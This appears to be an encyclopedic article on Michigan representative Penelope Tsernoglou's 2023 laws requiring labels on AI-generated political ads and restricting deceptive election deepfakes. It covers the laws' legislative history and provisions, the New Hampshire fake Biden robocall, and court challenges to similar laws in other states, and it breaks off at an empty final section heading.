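# Penelope Tsernoglou's case for regulating AI in elections

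## Tsernoglou and the Michigan election deepfake laws

Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democrat, represents East Lansing in the Michigan House of Representatives. In 2023 she chaired the House Elections Committee and was the lead sponsor of a package of bills on artificial intelligence (AI) in political campaigns. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed four of the bills that November. One law requires a disclosure on political advertisements made with AI. Another makes it a crime to spread certain convincing, unlabeled fakes of real people in the 90 days before an election. Tsernoglou has argued that such fakes mislead voters, that labels backed by penalties are the right response, and that Michigan should not wait for the federal government to act.

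She has represented the 75th district since 2023 and was an Ingham County commissioner from 2010 to 2016. According to the voter guide Branch, she had no opponent in the 2026 primary and advanced to the November general election; her current term runs to the end of the year. While Democrats controlled the House, she chaired the committee that first heard the bills. Her interest in AI extends beyond elections. WDET's *This local representative is regulating AI. She's less concerned about data centers* notes that she wants to stop AI from deciding health care claims, but also sponsored legislation to make data centres easier to build in Michigan.

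### Deepfakes and the 2024 campaign

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered by technical means so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The usual tool is a generative model, which is software that learns from many recordings or pictures and can then produce new ones on request, including a sentence in a particular person's voice.

Lawmakers worried about such fakes well before 2023. In 2019, Texas banned election deepfakes in the last 30 days of a campaign, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence for Political Campaigns* (2023), a nonpartisan analysis of the Michigan bills. By the approach of the 2024 presidential race, more people could make them. In their press release announcing the bills, Michigan House Democrats (2023) cited the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, among those who expected 2024 to be the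 first national campaign with widely accessible tools for imitating anyone's voice and generating realistic pictures of almost any scene. The same tools could run social media bots that converse nearly as well as people. That passage is unsigned background text, not a quotation from Tsernoglou, but she made a similar point about access in committee with a fake recording of President Joe Biden that a friend had produced in about three minutes, as Bridge Michigan reported. The president of Public Citizen, an advocacy group that backed the bills, acknowledged at the time that deepfakes were not yet common in American politics.

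### From five bills to four laws

Tsernoglou sponsored the two bills that created new duties, House Bill 5141 on advertisements and House Bill 5144 on deepfakes. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican from Vassar, sponsored House Bill 5143, which defined artificial intelligence. Two Democrats, Ranjeev Puri of Canton and Noah Arbit of West Bloomfield, sponsored the companion bills on criminal sentencing, House Bills 5142 and 5145 respectively. The four introduced the package on 12 October 2023. Public Citizen helped write the Michigan law and similar laws in several other states, according to Jackson's (2026) public radio report, *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*. The group also testified for the bills, as did the Michigan Department of State and the voting-reform organisation Voters Not Politicians.

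Five days after the bills were introduced, the Elections Committee approved them by six votes to none. The committee's two Republicans, Rachelle Smit and Jay DeBoyer, abstained, according to States Newsroom's *Lawmakers push forward on package addressing deepfakes in political ads* (2023). They had doubts about the speed and the practical details. Tsernoglou told reporters after the hearing that she wanted the rules in place before any election in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *House Elections Committee advances AI election bills* (2023).

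All five bills passed the House on 1 November. House Bill 5144 passed 60 to 50, according to *2023 House Bill 5144 / Public Act 265* (2023) from the legislative tracker MichiganVotes. Democrats held 56 of the 110 seats, so at least four Republicans voted yes. The House had first accepted an amendment from DeBoyer, which appears to have removed a clause letting plaintiffs bring any case in Ingham County, home of the state capital. The clause is in the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5144* (2023), the text as introduced, but not in the version the House passed.

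On 9 November the Senate narrowed the bill considerably, limiting its deepfake rule to media produced by AI. The House text had covered fakes that relied substantially on any technical means, rather than on a human impersonator. A forgery made by hand in ordinary editing software therefore falls outside the rule, however convincing it is. The Senate, which had 20 Democrats, passed the amended bill 20 to 16, and the House agreed to the changes the same day by 61 to 45. Backers called the package bipartisan, and it had Republican sponsors and some Republican votes, but there was no broad agreement between the parties.

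Whitmer signed House Bills 5141, 5143, 5144 and 5145 on 30 November. Public Citizen's *Michigan Becomes Fifth State to Regulate A.I. in Elections* placed Michigan after Texas, Minnesota, California and Washington. In a statement from the Michigan Governor's Office, *Governor Whitmer Signs Historic Election Bills Package* (2023), Whitmer spoke of "banning deepfakes and AI in campaign advertisements". That overstates the result, since under both new duties a campaign may still use AI if it attaches the right label. The laws took effect on 13 February 2024, two weeks before Michigan's presidential primary.

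House Bill 5142 never reached the governor. Its last listed action was a referral to a Senate committee on 2 November, according to Plural Policy's *HB 5142* (2023). The bill would have set sentencing guidelines for the felony of repeatedly failing to label a political advertisement, but the final version of House Bill 5141 contained no such felony.

Tsernoglou and Bierlein later sponsored two bills against sexual deepfakes of identifiable people, and Whitmer signed them on 26 August 2025, according to the Michigan Governor's Office in *Governor Whitmer Signs Bills to Protect Michiganders from Sexual Exploitation* (2025).

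### The label on AI-generated advertisements

The first duty comes from the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 263* (2023), the enacted form of House Bill 5141. It covers paid advertisements about a candidate, an election or a ballot question that contain any image, audio or video generated wholly or substantially with AI. Whoever creates, originally publishes or originally distributes such an advertisement must include a clear statement that AI generated it wholly or substantially. The duty applies all year. The act's text covers federal, state and local office, although state officials have not applied it to federal candidates.

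The form of the statement depends on the medium. On a poster or other graphic, the letters must be at least as large as most of the text. An audio advertisement must include a spoken statement, lasting at least three seconds, at the beginning or end. A video with sound needs both a spoken statement of at least three seconds and readable text on the screen for at least four seconds. The statement must always be in the same language as the advertisement.

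An advertisement needs the label even if it deceives no one, so an AI-generated picture of a cornfield requires it as much as an invented speech does. But much depends on what counts as AI. The Michigan Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 5143* (2023) defines it as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The system must also, among other things, perceive environments and turn those perceptions into models. This wording fits forecasting or scoring software better than it fits a picture generator. To apply the law to a cloned voice or a synthetic photograph, a court would have to treat it as one of the listed outputs, which is clearly what the sponsors intended.

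The act exempts:

- satire and parody;
- broadcasters that show the material in genuine news coverage, if they make clear that it does not accurately represent the person's speech or conduct;
- broadcasters that are paid to carry political advertisements;
- newspapers, magazines and websites that routinely carry news and commentary, if they have a written policy requiring the label and give it to advertisers;
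- businesses that the Michigan Public Service Commission or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal regulator of broadcasting and telephone calls, regulates, along with their affiliates.

A first violation is a civil infraction with a fine of up to $250. Later violations carry fines of up to $1,000 each, and every unlabelled advertisement that reaches the public counts as a separate violation. The act has no jail terms or felony penalties. Reports from October 2023 often give harsher penalties, such as 93 days in jail for a first offence, because the bill then before the House included them, along with a two-year felony for a third offence.

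A separate rule covers recorded telephone messages. A message that is wholly or substantially generated by AI and expressly urges people to vote for or against a candidate or ballot question must include the sentence "This message was generated in whole or substantially by artificial intelligence." A knowing violation is a misdemeanour punishable by up to 93 days in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both.

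### The rule on materially deceptive media

The second duty is narrower and more severe. The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 265* (2023), which began as House Bill 5144, restricts what it calls "materially deceptive media". An image, recording or video meets that description only if it falsely shows an individual saying or doing something that the individual did not say or do, if a reasonable viewer or listener would wrongly believe that the event took place, and if AI produced it. Distributing such media, or agreeing with someone else to distribute it, is an offence when all of the following are true as well:

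1. The person knows that the media misrepresents the individual it shows.
2. The distribution takes place within 90 days before an election. Primaries count, as do elections at every level from county to federal.
3. The person intends to damage a candidate's reputation or chances of election, and the distribution is reasonably likely to do so.
4. The person intends to change how people vote by deceiving them into taking the depicted speech or conduct for real, and the distribution is reasonably likely to have that effect.

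The enacted text requires the distributor to know that the media is false, so someone who carelessly forwards a fake, believing it is genuine, commits no offence. The bill as introduced would also have covered a person who "recklessly disregards" whether the media is false. The rule does not cover a fake that concerns only a ballot question, because the distributor must mean to harm a candidate. The person in the fake need not be that candidate, so an invented recording of a police chief accusing a candidate of a crime could qualify.

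The only exception is for labelled media. The label must tell the audience that the material has been manipulated by technical means and shows events that never happened. The act supplies a model sentence but accepts other wording. In a video, the label must stay on screen throughout. In an audio recording, it must be read aloud at both the beginning and the end, and on a still image it must be clearly visible and readable. The rules on lettering and language are much like those for advertisements. Media made by editing an existing image, recording or video must also direct the audience to the source of the unedited original.

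An advertiser can therefore satisfy the first duty but break the second. Four seconds of on-screen text and a three-second spoken statement that AI generated the video would be enough for an ordinary advertisement, but not for a deepfake in the 90-day window. A June 2026 advertisement for Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, ended with a statement that AI had generated the video, followed by a version of the deepfake disclaimer, according to a 2026 Bridge Michigan article.

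Unlike the rule on advertisements, the deepfake rule has no specific exemption for satire or news reporting. Most satire still falls outside the rule because a reasonable viewer would not believe it, as does a newsroom showing a fake to expose it, because the newsroom does not intend to deceive voters. Realistic satire is less secure because its legality would depend on a court's view of what a reasonable viewer would believe and what the maker intended.

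Four kinds of plaintiff can sue: the state attorney general, the person the fake depicts, a candidate it has injured or is likely to injure, and an organization representing voters it is likely to deceive. They can sue in the county where a party lives or in one where the fake could influence voters. They can seek a permanent injunction, a final court order to stop the distribution. The act rules out a preliminary injunction, which would stop it temporarily while the case is under way, and does not provide for damages. The plaintiff must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, that the defendant knew the media was false. Judges must also check whether each complaint is frivolous. They may order a plaintiff who files a frivolous complaint to pay the defendant's costs and legal fees, and may award costs and fees to any successful plaintiff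 except the attorney general.

The criminal penalties are separate from these lawsuits. A first violation is a misdemeanour punishable by up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. A violation within five years of a previous conviction is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Arbit's House Bill 5145 supplied the sentencing guideline for that felony. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law*, as compiled in July 2025, still contained the rule in its original wording.

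### Tsernoglou's statements on the laws

Her public reasons for the legislation come mainly from these occasions:

- 12 October 2023: the press release announcing the bills, which contains one quotation from her, quotations from her three co-sponsors and unsigned background.
- 17 October 2023: her remarks at the committee hearing and her answers to reporters afterwards.
- 25 October 2023: the radio interview in WDET's *Michigan lawmakers want to regulate AI* (2023).
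- Autumn 2023: a second radio discussion while the bills were pending, WDET's *Michigan bill aims to regulate artificial intelligence in political campaigns*.
- 30 November 2023: her quotations in the signing-day statements from the governor's office and Public Citizen.
- 1 December 2023: the press release on the signing from Michigan House Democrats (2023), which again mixes her words with unsigned text and quotations from allies.
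- 9 July 2026: her public radio interview with Colin Jackson.
- Summer 2026: her interview with Bridge Michigan about the laws' first two years.

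## Why she says deepfakes threaten voters

Tsernoglou has made her case in brief comments to reporters and in press releases, which together form a single argument. She says deepfakes are easy to make and people cannot tell them from real recordings, so voters get false ideas of what candidates think. In her view, a choice based on false information is not really the voter's own, and trust in government, already low, falls further. She offers evidence for the start of this argument but assumes most of the rest.

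### Her argument step by step

The claim she supports best is that almost anyone can make a fake. She told 9&10 News that it is "so easy to use AI to create images or video or audio" that passes for a real person, and that "you wouldn't know it". At the October 2023 hearing, she supported this with a fake of President Biden that her friend had made quickly. Bridge Michigan reported that the imitation Biden appeared to praise her bills with the words "No more malarky". Michigan Public described a fake message in which he told her to greet her children for him.

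The demonstration showed how little effort a fake takes, but it was weaker evidence that a fake would deceive anyone, because Tsernoglou told her colleagues what it was, and presidents do not usually send voice messages about the business of a state committee. Yet she then warned them that AI content was "currently indistinguishable from real-life images and sounds". She was more careful in a WDET discussion that autumn, where she called AI images "almost indistinguishable right now" from real ones. The weaker claim still supports her case, since a fake that fools one listener in ten could matter in a close race.

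Tsernoglou argues that deepfakes deprive voters of accurate knowledge of the candidates. She told reporters after the hearing that whoever people think is the best candidate, "those are their views and voters should know the truth", and that voters "shouldn't be influenced by something that's completely false". She assumes that enough voters will see and believe a fake before anyone corrects it, and that a fake does more damage to a voter's choice than the exaggeration and selective quotation that campaigns have always used. A reasonable argument for the second assumption is that people use recordings to check what others say about a candidate, so a forged recording makes that check unreliable. She does not make this argument, and the closest she comes is a line in the December 2023 press release from Michigan House Democrats about a system "where voters are empowered with the truth".

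In her fullest statement on trust, from the same release, she said "There's a lot of mistrust in government these days" and presented the laws as a way for Michigan to show that it stands against deceiving voters. She implies that deepfakes make the mistrust worse, but doesn't argue for it. In Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Curbs AI Election Deepfakes Ahead of Key 2024 Races* (2023), she added that the laws would "promote positive campaigning". Nothing else in her argument supports this claim, since the laws still allow truthful attacks and labelled fakes.

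### Fakes from real campaigns

In June 2023, four months before the hearing, the presidential campaign of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, shared a video with deepfake images of Donald Trump, his rival for the Republican nomination, hugging Anthony Fauci. Many Republican voters disliked Fauci, a former federal infectious disease official. A political committee supporting DeSantis also ran a television advertisement in which an AI-generated Trump voice attacked the Republican governor of Iowa.

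Tsernoglou told reporters that her bills could cover material like the Fauci images if it appeared "within 90 days of an election" and Michigan users could see it on social media. The deepfake rule would not have covered the actual video in the presidential race, because it came out about eight months before Michigan's primary. But the video does fit her account of the harm, since a Republican who believed the pictures would have misunderstood how Trump felt about Fauci, and a rival campaign could have benefited.

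A 2026 advertisement from Texas is a harder case. Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the US Senate, used an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, to deliver some of Talarico's most controversial statements. Talarico had made the remarks, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, but the advertisement altered some wording and dropped some context. Viewers may have come away with a slightly wrong idea of what Talarico thinks, though perhaps no more wrong than after an ordinary attack advertisement. "Completely false" is therefore a poor description of this advertisement, though it fits the Fauci images well.

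### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known American election deepfake appeared about seven weeks after Whitmer signed the Michigan bills, so it could not have prompted them. Tsernoglou does not appear to have commented on it publicly, but it is a good test of her argument because investigators later reconstructed almost every step.

On 20 January 2024, a political consultant named Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician used ElevenLabs voice-cloning software to make two versions of the recording and sent them back a little over an hour later, according to timestamps in the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

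The voice sounded like Biden's. It complained that Republicans were pushing independents and Democrats to take part in their primary, and added, "What a bunch of malarkey." It then said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and claimed that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Trump again. Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Kramer told investigators that he had written "malarkey" into the script because Biden's catchphrase gets people's attention. Tsernoglou's fake Biden had used the same word three months earlier.

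Kramer also falsified the caller ID, so recipients saw a number belonging to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Sullivan was helping to run an effort to get Democrats to write in Biden, who had not put his name on the New Hampshire ballot. On Sunday evening, two days before the primary, a calling company sent the message to likely Democratic voters. It had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m.

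At least some people believed the call was real. News21 reported that when Sullivan rang back one of the unfamiliar numbers on her phone, a woman told her, "I got a call from Joe Biden." Sullivan spent the rest of that evening and all of Monday trying to correct the message. According to Good Morning America, state officials initially counted about a dozen people who asked to come off the calling list and about half a dozen who complained. Neither figure shows how many stayed home. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, and Kramer cited the margin when he denied suppressing turnout (Ramer and Swenson, 2024, *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges*). But the wide margin doesn't rule out that the call cost Biden some votes.

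The FCC responded within weeks, confirming on 8 February 2024 that existing federal restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover voices made with AI. In September it fined Kramer $6 million, charging $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified and doubling the total because of the gravity of the case. But the fine was for the false caller ID. As Inside Global Tech (2024) pointed out, the agency did not accuse Kramer of breaking the robocall restrictions. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, settled for $1 million.

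In June 2025 a Belknap County jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had admitted to arranging the calls, and testified that he meant them as a warning about AI. Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. He argued that the voter suppression law therefore did not apply. His lawyers also said that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the federal fine.

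The League of Women Voters and three individual voters sued Kramer, who never appeared in court. In October 2025 a magistrate judge at the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2025) recommended judgment against him on all four claims. According to the League of Women Voters, the court then entered that judgment, finding that he had violated the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and two state laws on political messages. It awarded damages to the three voters and barred Kramer from sending deceptive AI robocalls. Because he did not contest the case, the judgment gives little indication of how those laws would fare against a determined defence.

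### Whether Michigan's rule would reach such a call

Suppose someone had sent the same recording to Michigan voters two days before a primary, with the deepfake rule in force. Most of the elements in the Michigan Legislature's text would be easy to show. Software produced the voice, and it would count as AI if a court accepted the state's awkward definition. Biden never spoke the words, a reasonable listener could believe he had, and the sender knew he hadn't. The sender also wanted to change people's voting behaviour by making them think they were hearing from the president.

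The rule would probably cover the call, but a conviction would not be certain. Prosecutors would have to prove that the sender intended to harm a candidate. They could argue that telling Biden's supporters to stay home was bound to lose him votes, but a defendant could answer, as Kramer did, that he was trying to warn people about AI. The defence that Biden was not really a candidate might also come up again if his name were missing from the ballot.

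Tsernoglou's argument is about harm to voters, but the offence depends on intended harm to candidates, so a small change to the facts would put the call outside the rule. For example, a call using a cloned voice of a county clerk could give voters of every party the wrong election date. That would deceive voters at least as badly as a false quotation does, yet the caller may have no particular candidate in mind. Michigan's separate disclosure rule for AI telephone messages might not cover the call either, since the message does not expressly urge a vote for or against anything.

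An older objection is that no new law was needed. Carl Szabo, a lawyer for the technology trade association NetChoice, made this argument to a congressional subcommittee in March 2024, in *Testimony of Carl Szabo*. He called the fake Biden robocall a case study in how existing law handles misuse of AI, and cited federal rules on voter suppression, robocalls and wire fraud. He also cited a New Hampshire law against falsely claiming that a candidate has withdrawn, but that law does not fit because the call did not say Biden had withdrawn.

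Later events partly supported Szabo's argument. The FCC fined Kramer under a 2009 law, and the civil plaintiffs won under a 1965 statute. But apart from voter intimidation, both federal legal grounds used against him depended on his use of the telephone, and the largest penalty depended on his using someone else's number. A fake video on social media involves no phone call or borrowed number, and Kramer was acquitted of the charges that dealt most directly with deceiving voters. That leaves some room for a law like Michigan's, but less than Tsernoglou's statements suggest.

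### Whether people can tell, and whether it matters

The claim that listeners cannot detect a fake was probably too strong in 2023. When Popular Science covered the January 2024 robocall, it pointed readers to an earlier article whose headline reported that deepfake audio fooled people "nearly 25 percent" of the time. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so that figure suggests people could hear a difference, though someone answering the phone on a Sunday evening would not be listening for one.

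Deepfakes have since become harder to detect, which strengthens Tsernoglou's case. The political scientist Lia Merivaki told the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) that earlier deepfakes were easy to detect, but that this "is not the case anymore". In a May 2024 Elon University survey reported by News21, 69% of Americans were not confident that most voters could detect fake media. The survey measured only people's confidence in other voters, who may be better or worse at detecting fakes than respondents assumed.

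Voters can't depend on chatbots to identify deepfakes. Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots on election falsehoods and on fakes. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves. The study covered six systems, according to Bode and Groome (2026) in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, and at least one of them, ChatGPT-4o, was two years old by then. Specialist tools can do better, but few voters have one available when they get a call. Szabo told Congress that the audio security company Pindrop traced the fake Biden voice to ElevenLabs with more than 99% confidence.

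A deepfake can fool voters without changing how they vote. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, told Jackson that political advertisements usually do not change voters' minds about candidates. Merivaki likewise said that deepfakes had not played a major role in shaping voters' attitudes in the past. If both are right, the weak point in Tsernoglou's argument is the assumption that voters who believe a deepfake will vote differently. News21 cited an apparent counterexample from Slovakia in 2023, when fake audio of a candidate discussing how to rig the election spread days before he lost, though he may well have lost without it.

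Brennen's point applies less to fakes meant to keep people from voting. The New Hampshire call, for example, was not meant to make anyone think worse of Biden. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the vote was off, according to Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. She won, but Vijay Rangarajan, the head of Britain's Electoral Commission, thinks a similar fake in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes". The Irish result does not support his forecast, but such a fake would only need to convince a candidate's supporters that there is no point in turning out, not change their political opinions.

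Deepfakes may threaten small races more than presidential ones. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University told News21 that she had expected AI to play a bigger part in the 2024 presidential contest than it had by that summer. She had become more worried about lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates and there are fewer local reporters to check a story. The Michigan law covers those elections, and Tsernoglou's argument is probably strongest there.

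AI advertisements can do harm without deceiving anyone. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that a voter who knows an advertisement is synthetic may still feel worse about the person in it. Tsernoglou told Bridge Michigan in 2026 that the sponsors "hadn't even considered" AI advertisements that might incite political violence. Her original argument does not cover either problem, because both can arise when everyone knows the video is fake.

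### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also make it easier for people to dismiss genuine recordings as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford Law School, told Axios that this is a bigger worry than AI media duping people. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen likewise told Jackson that fakes give "cover for actual bad actors" whose misconduct is on tape. These are expert opinions rather than measurements, but a politician caught on a recording has a clear incentive to call it fake and almost nothing to lose by trying.

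Tsernoglou's concern for trust and her general principle that voters should know the truth both touch on the liar's dividend, in which people disbelieve a real recording. Her argument, however, starts with a fake that people believe. After the New Hampshire call, an election expert told Fortune (2024) that deceivers could succeed without making anyone believe a particular lie, because "they just need to convince us that there is no truth."

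Jay DeBoyer, a Republican on the committee, raised one version of the problem at the October 2023 hearing. He imagined an opponent publishing something true about him. DeBoyer could go to court, call it fake and get an order to take it down, and the election would be over before anyone established the facts. Tsernoglou replied that the person complaining would have to prove the fakery with witnesses and other evidence, as in any other case. The final law further addresses his concern by banning preliminary injunctions and requiring a higher standard of proof.

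Those safeguards stop a candidate from using the deepfake rule to get a quick court order against a real recording, but not from telling reporters that the recording is fake. Tsernoglou's warning that "you wouldn't know it" makes that denial easier to believe.

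## Why she chose labels and penalties over a ban

Tsernoglou wanted a milder rule than a ban, one that let campaigns keep using deepfakes if they told voters. The harm she says deepfakes do to voters could also be a reason to forbid them before elections, as some states do. Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) reports that Minnesota and Texas prohibit political deepfakes for a set number of days before a vote, and that Maryland prohibits them all year.

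### Her argument for disclosure

Tsernoglou told the House on 1 November 2023, the day it passed the bills, that anyone who wanted to fake an opponent's words or images could "go on and be sleazy, no one is stopping you", Davidson reported for the news site Michigan Advance. She asked only that they follow "some simple guidelines so voters know what you're up to".

Choosing labels over a ban fits her account of the harm, since a label that voters notice and understand should prevent a false belief without removing the speech. It also leaves campaigns free to use AI for cartoons and stock pictures.

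She also pointed out that campaigns already had to put disclaimers on fundraising emails, mailers and yard signs. That precedent is a fair answer to anyone who finds compulsory labels strange. But campaigns have much more reason to resist a label stating that the events in a video never happened, because it can ruin the video's effect, whereas a line naming who paid for a yard sign leaves the sign's message intact.

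Tsernoglou wanted a light penalty for an ordinary citizen's first offence. The bills before the October 2023 hearing set it at a $250 fine, which she called a warning to deter further violations that could lead to jail, according to Bridge Michigan. Political professionals faced up to 93 days in jail for a first offence. The sponsors also said they wanted to punish people who create and distribute fakes, not those who unknowingly pass them on, Michigan Public reported.

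The Michigan Legislature's final text protects people who unknowingly share deepfakes, but it only partly keeps the lighter treatment planned for first violations. The first fine for an unlabelled advertisement is still $250, but campaigns and other paid groups produce most of those advertisements. Under the deepfake rule, anyone's first violation is a crime punishable by up to 90 days in jail, so the ordinary citizen who was supposed to get a warning gets one only if a prosecutor decides to be lenient.

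### Objections from other legislators

Rachelle Smit, who abstained in the committee vote, thought the bills were moving too fast and wanted to "hear a little bit more from the experts". Tsernoglou replied that she was "open to improvements" and invited colleagues to draft amendments, but said the Legislature had about two months to finish if the rules were to cover the 2024 campaign. The deadline was real, but Smit had a point, since a few more weeks with experts might have fixed the law's awkward definition of AI.

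On the House floor, Smit went further and argued that the bills were ripe for abuse and violated the state and federal constitutions. In Davidson's account, the closest Tsernoglou came to a reply was her comparison with mailers and yard signs, which doesn't address abuse and answers only part of the constitutional objection.

DeBoyer feared that a court could take down a true advertisement until after the vote, and he doubted that circuit judges would impose the sanctions in the bill. Tsernoglou replied that the accuser must prove the advertisement is fake. That is correct about a final judgment, but DeBoyer was worried about what happens before one. Goldberg (2025), in *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details*, notes that campaigns will probably ask for an injunction at about the time they sue, before the two sides have exchanged evidence. A judge would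 then have to decide with little evidence.

Michigan's ban on preliminary injunctions removes that danger, but it also keeps a candidate who is the victim of a deepfake from getting a quick order. The candidate may win the case only after losing the election. Goldberg observes that legislators who testified for such laws stressed the need for fast relief. Michigan gave it up to protect true advertisements. Failing to stop a deepfake quickly is probably a safer mistake for a court than blocking a true advertisement, but the ban leaves the civil remedy weak in the last weeks of a campaign.

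Two Democrats who voted for the bills had doubts about punishment. Jamie Churches, a former teacher, feared that young people eager to go viral would not think about the criminal consequences. Dylan Wegela wanted a clear line between "uncle Bob creating their own deep fake" and political actors who mislead voters on purpose. Under the final law, posting a fake is an offence only if the person means to hurt a candidate and to trick people into voting differently. This exempts a teenager who posts one only as a joke, but a private citizen who intends both faces the same penalties as a campaign manager.

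### The constitutional problem

The First Amendment protects political speech, including many false statements. When a law restricts speech based on its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Election deepfake laws tend to meet the first requirement but not the second.

California's Assembly Bill 2839 is the clearest example of a ban that failed in court. It prohibited deceptive, digitally made media about candidates, election officials and voting equipment, starting 120 days before an election and in some cases continuing until 60 days after it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked the law in October 2024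 and struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

Mendez shared much of Tsernoglou's reasoning. He found that deepfakes threaten election integrity and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, and he mentioned the fake Biden robocall. But he objected that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not flattering ones. He also thought the law's test of whether a video was "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's chances was too vague. An invented clip of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might please her supporters and put off everyone else.

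He thought California had less restrictive options. Defamation and privacy law already covered some fakes, and the state could pay for public education, rely on fact-checking, or write a narrower law against lies about when and where to vote.

Mendez ruled against California's statute even though it allowed satire that carried a disclaimer. The required lettering was so large that it could fill the screen, which he wrote "would kill the joke". California compared the disclaimer with campaign finance disclosures, much as Tsernoglou had compared hers with yard signs. Mendez rejected the comparison and added that compelled statements would face strict scrutiny anyway. His order protects only the people who sued.

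Michigan's deepfake rule has both features that troubled Mendez most. It applies only when the distributor intends to harm a candidate and that harm is "reasonably likely". The rule is otherwise more modest than California's. Anyone in Michigan may publish a labelled fake, whereas California barred most speakers outright. Michigan's rule also applies for a shorter period, the label's lettering need not fill a screen, and not every recipient of a fake can sue for damages. Those differences would help show that the law is narrowly tailored. They might not help against a claim of viewpoint discrimination, because Mendez held that a law with that defect is invalid in every application.

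Michigan's separate label for AI advertisements looks easier to defend. It applies to both flattering and hostile advertisements and exempts satire, though it still compels speech. California has a similar requirement for candidates and political action committees, which remained law when Mendez first blocked the broader law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). A third California law, which made social media companies remove reported election deepfakes within 72 hours, failed on a different ground. Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Michigan did not impose a removal duty.

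Two rulings in 2026 are a bigger problem for Tsernoglou's approach because the laws involved allowed labelled fakes. In January a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law, whose disclaimer had nearly the same wording as Michigan's. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the judge held the state had not shown that educating voters would work less well than the law. Hawaii's restrictions ran from February to November in election years, much longer than Michigan's 90 days, but the judge's argument about education does not depend on the length of the window.

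Senator Janet Ellis, who sponsored Montana's AI law, defended it almost exactly as Tsernoglou defended hers. "It doesn't prohibit that from going up. It just requires disclosure," Ellis said in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. The federal court case concerned a conservative group's mailers, one of which showed a state representative in front of an altered petrol pump where fuel cost an "arm" and a "leg", according to the Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

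In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled for the group on First Amendment grounds (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The commentator Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, traced the injunction to concerns about viewpoint discrimination, the same weakness Mendez found in California. Requiring only a label is therefore not a sufficient defence if the duty to label depends on whether the fake criticizes someone.

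Minnesota's outright ban is still in force. Kohls challenged it with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without a label. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law, on grounds unrelated to its constitutionality. Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, explained that Franson had waited more than sixteen months to ask for an injunction against a law she had voted for. Kohls could not sue on the evidence he had offered. His videos carried a parody label and so were not realistic enough to count as deepfakes, which means a clear label can put a video outside the law even under a ban.

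The appeals court later refused to rehear the case, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page Kohls's lawyers wrote and have since updated. The trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a lawsuit by the social media company X. In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed X's Section 230 claim but did not rule on its First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. No judge in either case has yet decided whether Minnesota may ban election deepfakes.

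None of these decisions binds judges in Michigan, which is in a different federal circuit. But they suggest that Tsernoglou was right to avoid a ban and too confident that a label would settle the legal question. The legal risk is lower for sexual deepfakes, which she and Bierlein later addressed. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought a law against AI-generated intimate images was much easier to defend than California's restrictions on political speech.

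### Whether voters notice labels

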